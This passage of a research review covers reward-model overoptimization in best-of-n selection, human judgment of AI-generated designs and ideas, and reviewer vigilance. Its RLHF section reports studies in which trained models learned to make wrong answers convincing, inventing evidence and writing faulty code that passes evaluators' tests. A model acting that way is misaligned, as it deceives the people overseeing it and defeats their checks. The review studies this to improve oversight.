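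The formula is also only a leading-order estimate, accurate when n is very large. It leaves out the base rate and overstates how high the best of a few candidates will score. In the example, the chance of a good winner peaks at five or six candidates, close to n*, but doesn't fall back to 50% until there are about 60. If the good candidates had the wider spread and the lower average, increasing n would first lower the chance of a good winner and then raise it.

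### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues ran the first large test of whether quality rises and then falls as a judge picks from more answers. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They had this model compare about 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the comparisons, and used the smaller models as judges for best-of-n. As n grew, the large model's scores for the chosen answers first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

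The curve followed a simple formula:

true score gained = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection moves the output away from what the generator normally produces. For best-of-n, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 at n = 10, 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the judge. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

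Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unfamiliar to the judge. For example, a judge may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise quality always rises with the score. Larger judges and judges with more training data did better, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger generator produced better answers from the start, gained less from selection, and peaked at nearly the same d.

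Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much selection a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on d². They tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people, and the formula fitted the results closely. The gain depends on whichever quantity is smaller. If ln M is smaller, selecting harder adds nothing and risks overoptimization. As K is about ln n − 1 for best-of-n, the number of candidates worth searching can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons behind the judge. More judgment also has sharply diminishing returns. Taken literally, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would require a trillion.

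Both experiments measured answers to written prompts. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. The robot's AI model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator picked one by predicting their results. The researchers added errors to the simulator's predictions, such as wrong object positions or an arm that responded too strongly, to compare this judge with a perfect one on 60 tasks.

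| | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty judge | 75 candidates, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

On average, even the faulty judge helped, achieving about half of the possible gain in safe completions but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. On some tasks, though, results got worse with more candidates. When placing a banana with an arm that responded too weakly in the simulator, the robot broke a safety rule in four of ten runs with five candidates and in eight of ten with 50. Khattar and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate the effect, and ten runs is a small sample, so these results show that reversals can happen but not how often.

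In a further test, the researchers discarded every movement that the faulty judge predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. Over the same set of decisions, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Violations persisted because a larger pool contained more dangerous movements that looked safe to the judge, and no rule based on the judge's own predictions can remove them.

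### How often more candidates do harm

Best-of-n makes heavy use of a small part of the judge's range. If Q(u) is the average true quality of candidates at score percentile u, the expected quality of the winner is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The term n uⁿ⁻¹ shows how likely the winner is to come from each percentile. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time. A judge can therefore rank nearly all candidates well and still fail at best-of-n because of errors in the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere.

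They looked for such failures in public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, which gave 65 combinations with 32 answers to each prompt. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one combination, where Eurus-RM-7B was the judge. It peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three other judges, accuracy fell from the start, by 8 to 17 points.

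Yano and colleagues came closer to suggesting that the problem is common. They had six reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Wrong answers often had a wider spread of scores than right ones, which by their theory should eventually make best-of-n fail. The two findings are compatible, because "eventually" may mean thousands of candidates and Gui and colleagues tested no more than 32. The evidence suggests that failure is the exception when a user compares a few dozen answers with a decent judge, but it is much weaker for searches over thousands.

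### Deciding when to stop

If more candidates can do harm, one remedy is to generate fewer. Gui and colleagues choose a limit on n, the number of candidates, using answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. On half of the prompts, they check whether the top-scoring answers are worse than average and, if so, set a limit. They then test it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using 32 candidates. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was under one point because most needed no limit.

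The top-score check predicted very well where a limit would help, but the judge's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs of answers predicted it about as well. Unlike pairwise accuracy, the check also shows at which n the failure appears. However, it requires someone to find out which answers are correct, which uses the scarce judgment that best-of-n was supposed to save. A test with 32 answers per prompt also can't reveal a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores, so it can't rule out failure in a search over 1,000 answers.

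Yano and colleagues' method doesn't need answers marked right or wrong. After generating at least 32 candidates, it fits two overlapping bell curves to their scores and assumes that the higher curve contains the right answers. If the lower curve is wider, the method calculates n* and stops once the number of candidates has passed it. They mainly report results for a reward model that was especially prone to overoptimization. On the datasets where accuracy fell as n grew, early stopping raised accuracy and saved computing time. It did not improve accuracy where more candidates kept helping.

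The method fails if wrong answers score higher on average, since it then treats them as the right ones. It can also fail if the scores don't form two recognisable groups. The minimum of 32 may be too late, because in the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the chance of a good winner has already dropped from 65% to 56% by then. Gui and colleagues also found that when they used only the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit would help, the predictions were worse than chance. That measure is cruder than fitting two curves, but any method based only on scores can do no more than estimate which high scores are deserved.

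### Distrusting the top score

Another approach keeps all the candidates but relies less on the highest score. Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. With 75 candidates, it raised the rate of safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. When the error was noise in the positions of objects, the gain was only 1.3 percentage points. The best degree of randomness also varied with the type of error, which a user may not know. Selection that is too random discards useful information in the scores.

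They also tried changing the weights of safety and task progress in the score. On one group of tasks, the new weights combined with soft selection raised safe completions from 34 to 43 of 50 runs. On the other types of error, the new weights either made results worse or increased both safe completions and violations.

Pessimistic selection lowers the scores of unfamiliar candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network does this well for answers like those it trained on and badly for strange ones, so its error measures how unusual an answer is. They subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and pick the answer with the highest result. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder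 sets. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from a large n. But on the two harder sets, simply choosing the most ordinary answer worked better than also using the reward model's scores, which were so unreliable there that they made the selection worse. Yu and colleagues used a small generator and mostly one older reward model, and a stronger judge's scores would presumably have deserved more weight.

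In the researchers' example, the top rank went from a long, wrong answer that was not in the required format to a short, correct one that was. Preferring typical answers works well when right answers look alike, but it would probably work badly for research ideas or designs, where the best candidate may be unusual.

### Checking a judge as the generator improves

All of these remedies work better if users know how reliable the judge is, and the natural way to find out is to test it on the generator's latest outputs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this test can mislead when the judge checks only part of the task. Suppose a solution needs both the right format and the right answer, and the judge checks only the format. A common measure of a judge is the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, where 100% is perfect and 50%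 is no better than a coin toss. If q is the share of failures that have the right format, a perfect format judge gets 1 − q/2.

In one experiment on school mathematics, q rose from 16% to 96% as training taught the generator to use the right format. A perfect judge's result would have fallen from 92% to 52% without any change in the judge, because almost no formatting failures were left to detect.

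Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining a judge on the latest outputs, as a developer might after seeing this result, can do real damage because the new data contain few examples of the failures the judge is meant to catch. In a study of tasks involving heart recordings, retraining made the judge worse at its own part of the job on outputs from elsewhere and increased violations of the task's constraints. They recommend testing a judge on the type of failure it is responsible for and keeping old examples of that failure in its training data.

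### A few accurate evaluations or a huge search

Someone with little time could judge a few candidates carefully or have a machine judge thousands roughly. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models this choice as a search for a partner. Each person is a point in a space with k personality traits as its dimensions, and the searcher wants the closest match. Meeting someone in person reveals the true distance. A dating platform instead compares AI imitations of people, which have random errors in every trait.

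Liang proves that a finite number of meetings beats the platform even if it can search infinitely many people. The platform can at best find someone whose imitation perfectly matches the searcher's, but both imitations contain errors, so the real person will still be some distance away. With more meetings, the expected distance to the best match shrinks towards zero. Seventeen meetings are enough to beat the platform when there is one trait, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the errors are 0.05.

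When there are enough traits, the better of two people met in person is a closer match than the platform's choice from 10,000. In simulations with an error variance of 0.05 per trait, this was true with 150 or more traits.

Meeting two people beats the platform, but both barely improve on meeting one person at random. With 150 traits, nearly everyone is almost equally far from the searcher. The average distance is 0.993 for a random person and 0.990 for the better of two. The model also assumes that as traits are added, the real differences in each trait shrink while the error in each stays the same. At 150 traits, the variance of the combined error is about 15 times that of the real differences. The platform would do much better if a few traits mattered most, or if some traits predicted others. Liang also notes that making the imitations more accurate would help without limit, while the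 benefit of adding candidates is limited.

Combining the two methods is another possibility. Liang conjectures that when there are many traits, letting the platform choose which people to meet is worth less than meeting one more person at random. With moderate noise, the opposite is true. Return to the example in which quality and noise are equally variable. A noisy search over 1,000 candidates finds one with an expected quality of 2.3, and a perfect judge who sees ten random candidates finds one of 1.5. If the noisy judge picks the top ten of the 1,000 and the perfect judge chooses among them, the result is about 3.0, close to the 3.2 that a perfect judge of all 1,000 would achieve. Whether to search widely first therefore depends on how much the rough scores reveal. (A later section covers language models that do this kind of filtering.)

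### Which results apply to human judges

The precision formula applies to people as much as to software, because it only counts correct and incorrect verdicts. But its error rates are fixed, whereas the patent examiners in the previous section granted more applications when they had less time. If extra candidates make reviewers hurry, the ceiling falls as n grows.

Averaging several people's scores reduces noise because people make partly different mistakes. Rescoring an answer with the same reward model doesn't help, since the score is normally the same every time. In the example where quality and noise vary equally, averaging the scores of four independent readers would raise the expected quality of the answer picked from 100 from 1.77 to 2.24, but would take four times as much reading time. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the readers share, such as a liking for confident prose.

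For human judges, the least safe assumption is probably that errors are independent of quality. A generator trained on human approval may produce bad answers with the features that raters tend to like. The scores of bad candidates could then have the wide spread that makes a large n harmful. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments above don't test it, because they define true quality by a reward model, a simulator or a known correct answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they really want.

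People also rarely score thousands of candidates, so they may never reach the extreme scores at which reward models fail. That protection disappears if software ranks the candidates first and shows people only the top few, because the software has already selected those for looking good.

A human judge can also reject every candidate, which best-of-n doesn't allow. If a faulty patch would do four times as much harm as a correct one would do good, and even the best-looking patch has less than an 80% chance of being correct, the reviewer should use none of them or ask for more evidence.

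## How people choose among many AI-made options

People may find the best option less often in a larger set for two reasons. Each extra option is another chance for something mediocre to look best, so this happens even if their skill stays the same. People may also examine each option less well when there are many to compare. Raw accuracy figures don't separate this decline in judgment from the first effect.

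### Finding the best of 2, 8 or 16 designs

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students to pick the best drone from sets of AI-generated designs. Most were taking an engineering course, and 29 flew drones as a hobby. Each student solved three problems, with 2, 8 and 16 designs to choose from. For each problem, they chose once using 3D pictures, once using performance figures and once using both. The "best" design was the one that scored highest in a flight simulator, with equal weight on hover time, two measures of lift, and cost.

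| Designs shown | Correct by random guessing | Correct with pictures only | Correct with figures only | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11% | 97% | 64% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1% | 48% | 30% |
| 16 | 6.25% | 1% | 41% | 24% |

A simple way to remove lucky guesses is to assume that each participant either recognises the best design or picks at random. With n designs, the share who recognise it is then

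(accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With figures only, this share falls from 94% to 40% and then 37%, so luck explains little of the drop. With both figures and pictures, it falls only from 28% to 20% and then 19%, so most of that drop in raw accuracy came from a lower chance of guessing correctly.

The correction still doesn't account for the extra rivals. Suppose a judge sees each design's quality with the same random error however many designs there are, and all the rivals are equally far behind the best. A judge who is right 97% of the time with two designs would be right about 86% of the time with eight and 79% with 16. Participants who saw only figures did much worse than that. A judge who is right 64% of the time with two designs would be right about 24% of the time with eight and 14% with 16, and participants who saw both formats did better than that. By this measure, judgment got worse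 with more designs for participants who saw only figures, but not for those who saw both formats.

Even the decline with figures only may have little to do with set size, because each set was for a different problem. In the set of two, the better drone hovered twice as long as the other, lifted nearly twice as much and cost less. In the set of eight, the best drone could lift 45 kg but cost $995, while another hovered just as long, lifted only 11 kg and cost $623. About a quarter of participants chose the $623 drone from the figures, perhaps because they weighted cost more heavily than the formula did. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to test set size. A proper test would draw 2, 8 and 16 designs from the same pool for the same problem.

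### Judging by appearance

The comparison between pictures and numbers is much better controlled, because participants saw the same designs in every format. When they saw only pictures, 89% preferred the more conventional of the two drones, which was the worse one. More than a third of those who had picked the better drone from its numbers switched to the conventional one when they saw numbers and pictures together. One participant wrote that a design in another set had the best statistics, but "I don't think it would actually work in real life".

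These doubts had some basis. The instructions warned that the AI's designs might not work and asked participants to use their engineering knowledge, and the simulator left out matters such as maintenance and vibration. But participants could tell little about hover time or cost from a picture, and they seem to have judged by symmetry instead. This habit hurt their choices because the best design in each of the three sets had an unusual layout. It would do less harm where ordinary-looking designs are better.

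A preference for the ordinary could also waste the variety that AI generators offer. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested whether people who see a grid of designs drift towards the average of the set. They used handmade posters instead of AI output to control the variety. For each of eight themes, they arranged posters from sparse to crowded and built two sets of eight, one covering the whole range and one clustered near the middle. Fifty people chose the poster they liked most from each set. They picked one of the two middle posters 56% of the time in the varied sets and 34% of the time in the clustered sets, compared with 25% by chance.

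Chen and Jiao conclude that people favour the middle more when the options are varied, but their comparison is flawed. The clustered sets contained four posters from the middle position, and the analysis counted only two. If people liked the other two just as much, they chose a middle poster about 68% of the time, more often than in the varied sets. The 56% is better evidence of a drift towards the middle, although people may like posters that are neither bare nor cluttered. Asking people to rate each poster on its own would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

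### Whether more options make people less satisfied

Choice overload is psychologists' term for the idea that too many options leave people confused and less happy with what they choose. In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024) showed 240 students sets of 4 to 24 mugs, with 40 students at each of six set sizes. Students shown more mugs felt more overwhelmed and confused. Satisfaction was highest with 12 mugs and lower with 4 or 24. The study measured satisfaction by how much students agreed that they would have bought their top choice, which doesn't show whether they chose well.

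Other experiments have found no such effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Overload probably depends on the situation, such as whether people already know what they want. The mug experiment therefore doesn't justify a general rule that AI tools should show a dozen options.

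Showing people very few options also has drawbacks. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, while an AI system limited them to one, two, four or six actions. People with only one action made more accurate decisions, because that action was always correct. But they felt less autonomy and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over time. If the AI had been less reliable, they could not have avoided its mistakes.

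### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

People choosing among research ideas have only written proposals to judge, unlike people choosing among drone designs, who can see performance figures before anything is built. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how well reviewers' scores for proposals matched the scores given after the ideas were tested. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. Each recruit spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

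The table shows average scores out of 10 for the proposals and for the finished projects.

| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals, but lower on every measure as finished projects. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further, with overall scores dropping by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones. The human ideas act as a control because stricter marking of finished work would lower both groups' scores.

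Reviewers of proposals often assumed the project would succeed. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Impractical plans made some AI proposals more appealing. One relied on a dataset that did not exist. In six others, the researcher used automatic scoring instead of the proposed study with human raters. Those six changes don't explain the gap, because it was just as large without those projects.

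The way the AI ideas were selected may have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. If the AI ranker rewarded the same superficial features as human reviewers, it would have favoured proposals that looked better than they were. The human ideas did not go through such a search. The study can't separate this effect from a general weakness in the AI's ideas.

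The scores predicted outcomes poorly within each group, which is the most important result for anyone selecting from proposals. The correlation between an idea's overall score as a proposal and as a finished project was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement scores on AI ideas, it was −0.32. If scores and outcomes are roughly normally distributed, picking the highest-scoring of ten proposals raises expected quality by 1.54 standard deviations times this correlation. The gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation when the correlation is 0.16, and there is no gain when it is zero.

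These estimates are rough. With so few ideas, both overall results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.3, and disagreement among reviewers of the finished work lowers the measured correlation. Still, the results are a reason to spend less effort on ranking proposals and more on small trials of several. Full trials are expensive, at about $2,660 per idea in pay at the study's rates, before computing. Si and colleagues suggest that AI agents could eventually run the experiments, or that a model trained on past results could predict which ideas will work. Its predictions would also be imperfect, but they would at least be based on outcomes rather than first impressions.

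### Many candidates, few distinct ideas

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic, or 5%, were distinct, as Si, Yang and Hashimoto found in the earlier study that produced the ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024).

Duplicates weaken best-of-n selection because its benefits come from independent attempts. If quality is normally distributed, a perfect judge picking from 4,000 independent ideas can expect the best to be 3.6 standard deviations above average. If duplicates reduce the pool to the equivalent of 200 independent ideas, that falls to 2.7. An imperfect judge who overrates one idea will probably also overrate its near-copies.

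Duplicates also take up reviewers' time. At a minute each, 4,000 ideas take 67 hours to read and 200 take just over three. Software can remove most duplicates by comparing texts, but it may miss some that are worded differently or discard an idea that differs in an important detail. The 5% figure describes one agent from 2024, and other models and prompts may produce fewer duplicates, but the number of outputs is never a reliable count of the number of options.

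### Training on human approval

A person who picks an attractive but wrong answer makes one mistake, but a model trained on such choices learns to produce more answers like it. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the first section described.

A model can win more approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half of its answers are right, and hurried raters approve 80% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones, for a total approval of 62.5%. If the model becomes right 60% of the time, approval rises to 66%. If it stays right half the time but raters now approve 65% of its wrong answers, approval rises to 72.5%. The second change raises approval more, and for a hard task it may also be easier to learn.

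In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading, so evaluators could not check everything. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests.

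For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. A pilot had shown that evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
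|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it, so they weren't trying less hard.

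Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and included invented evidence that evaluators found persuasive. The faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One program passed four tests written by evaluators but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

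The researchers also trained models with a reward for output that was actually correct. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, made wrong outputs more convincing.

### Whether ordinary training has this effect

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the original paper's code and argue that the setup made honest success nearly impossible. In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good. The model being trained saw so little of the passage that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could do little except guess and argue well.

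Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with staying near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the model and partly on the missing text.

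*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who lack time to check long sources. That scenario is reasonable, but their paper didn't describe it. Their evaluators also had three minutes to search the passage, so a reward model that sees none of it is a much worse judge than they were.

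Chandna and colleagues retrained models but didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators, so their critique doesn't overturn the human measurements. They also retested only one of the three setups. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there. Together, the two studies suggest that training makes wrong answers more persuasive when the reward can't detect errors, and that this effect can disappear when it can. Wen and colleagues did not show that standard training usually misleads people. Both studies used small models, so neither measures the size of the effect in today's leading systems.

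*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports further evidence of the trade-off. After training on feedback, a model received the top satisfaction rating for more than 80% of its responses, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, it also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading.

Ratings can distort training even without such persuasion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that many raters answered inconsistently in two collections of human feedback. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. The errors leaned in particular directions, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not cancel them out.

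One remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) studies shopping assistants and collects feedback after simulating what happens next, such as whether a product has the features the buyer wanted. In its experiment with people, buyers learned the outcome and could then keep or return the item. The model trained on immediate ratings scored marginally higher for satisfaction at the time of the conversation, the only time when most systems collect ratings. Simulation avoids the wait for a real outcome, but it works only if the simulator can predict consequences the rater would have missed.

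## Fatigue, rare errors and habituation

Reviewers at work may judge hundreds of items a day. At least four effects could cause them to miss errors, though people tend to blame fatigue. Reviewers can get worse at spotting errors over a long session. They miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Their decisions can drift towards an easy default over a run of cases. And someone who approves one harmless request after another may stop reading them, which psychologists call habituation. The cause matters because rest can help a tired reviewer but doesn't change how rare errors are.

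As in content moderation, the base rate is the share of items that are bad. A miss is a bad item the reviewer passes, and a false alarm is a good item the reviewer flags.

### Detection over a long watch

Radar operators in the Second World War spotted fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) recounts how this led the psychologist Norman Mackworth to test Royal Air Force observers in the laboratory. They watched a clock hand for two hours and reported each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a decline now called the vigilance decrement. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline,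 but that urging observers to pay attention had no effect.

Observers might report fewer signals because they have become worse at recognising them, or because they want stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as detections:

d′ = z(share of targets reported) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(share of targets reported) + z(false alarm rate)]

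Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the observer tells targets from everything else. The criterion, c, rises as the observer becomes more reluctant to report a target, which lowers both detections and false alarms.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes over a watch. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity usually fell, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that observers in many modern tasks make almost no false alarms to begin with. A stricter criterion can then lower only detections, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson's team asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals and gave some of them other animals as lures, which produced more false alarms. When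 the researchers compared only targets and lures, they found that the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but they don't think this explanation holds for all vigilance tasks. Some losses may also come from lapses, when the observer briefly stops watching.

For reviewers, it matters more whether the decline occurs at work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues knew of only four earlier field studies, with mixed results. They analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English breast screening programme, which 360 experts had read at their own pace. Cancer detection did not change significantly over the course of 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The experts sped up from 74 seconds per case to 55 and called back fewer women for further tests, 3.2% instead of 4.7%, mostly by avoiding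 false alarms. The order of the cases doesn't explain these changes, because pairs of experts had read many of the batches in opposite orders, and both experts became faster and recalled fewer women as they went.

The study is large, but cancers are rare, so it can't rule out a modest decline in detection. For every five extra cases, the odds of detection could have changed by a factor of anywhere from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that over the first 100 cases, detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%.

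Reading an AI-written report is more like reading mammograms than watching Mackworth's clock, because the item stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished. Someone who monitors an AI agent live, looking for a brief sign of trouble, is closer to the clock task. Reviewers who can't set their own pace may also tire sooner. (A later section covers the working conditions of content moderators.)

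### Rare errors

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. This is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in their main result, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

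In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases in that workload had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test mammograms in one sitting, knowing that it was a study.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
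|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected them. But the settings differed in more than the base rate. No patient's treatment depended on the laboratory readings, and each clinic case had only one reader. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more careful with real patients, which would have narrowed the gap between the clinic and the laboratory.

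A reviewer has good reason to want more evidence when errors are rare. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should flag an item only if its appearance is more typical of bad items than of good ones by at least this factor:

(1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where b is the base rate. If both mistakes cost the same, the factor is 1 when half the items are bad and 99 when 1% are. A reviewer who follows this rule misses more bad items but also raises fewer false alarms. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, as it might in cancer screening, the factor at 1% falls back to 1, and the reviewer should be as quick to flag as when half the items are bad and both mistakes cost the same.

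The experiments mostly fit this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the most precise studies found the smallest shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. However, the hospital study's error rates imply that sensitivity (d′) was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter criterion may not fully explain its results.

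People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that they inspect less of each image and that most of their misses are targets they never looked at. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses to wandering attention instead. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that some laboratory misses may be slips by people in the habit of pressing the "absent" key.

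The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they were right. This remedy also raised false alarms.

Feedback can also make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the right answer after every image, presumably because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes do the opposite, counting more borderline items as targets when real ones become scarce. Reviewers of AI output often don't learn what they missed, so laboratory results with constant feedback may overstate the effect on them.

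### What better AI gains and loses

If an AI system makes fewer errors, its reviewers have less reason to look closely and may miss a larger share of the errors that remain. This is an inference from experiments on searching images, none of which tested reviewers while an AI system improved.

Even if it is right, fewer errors usually get through. Take 1,000 items and the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured. If half the items are bad, reviewers miss 7% of 500, or 35. If 1% are bad, they miss 30% of 10, or three. The number of missed errors is

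items × base rate × miss rate

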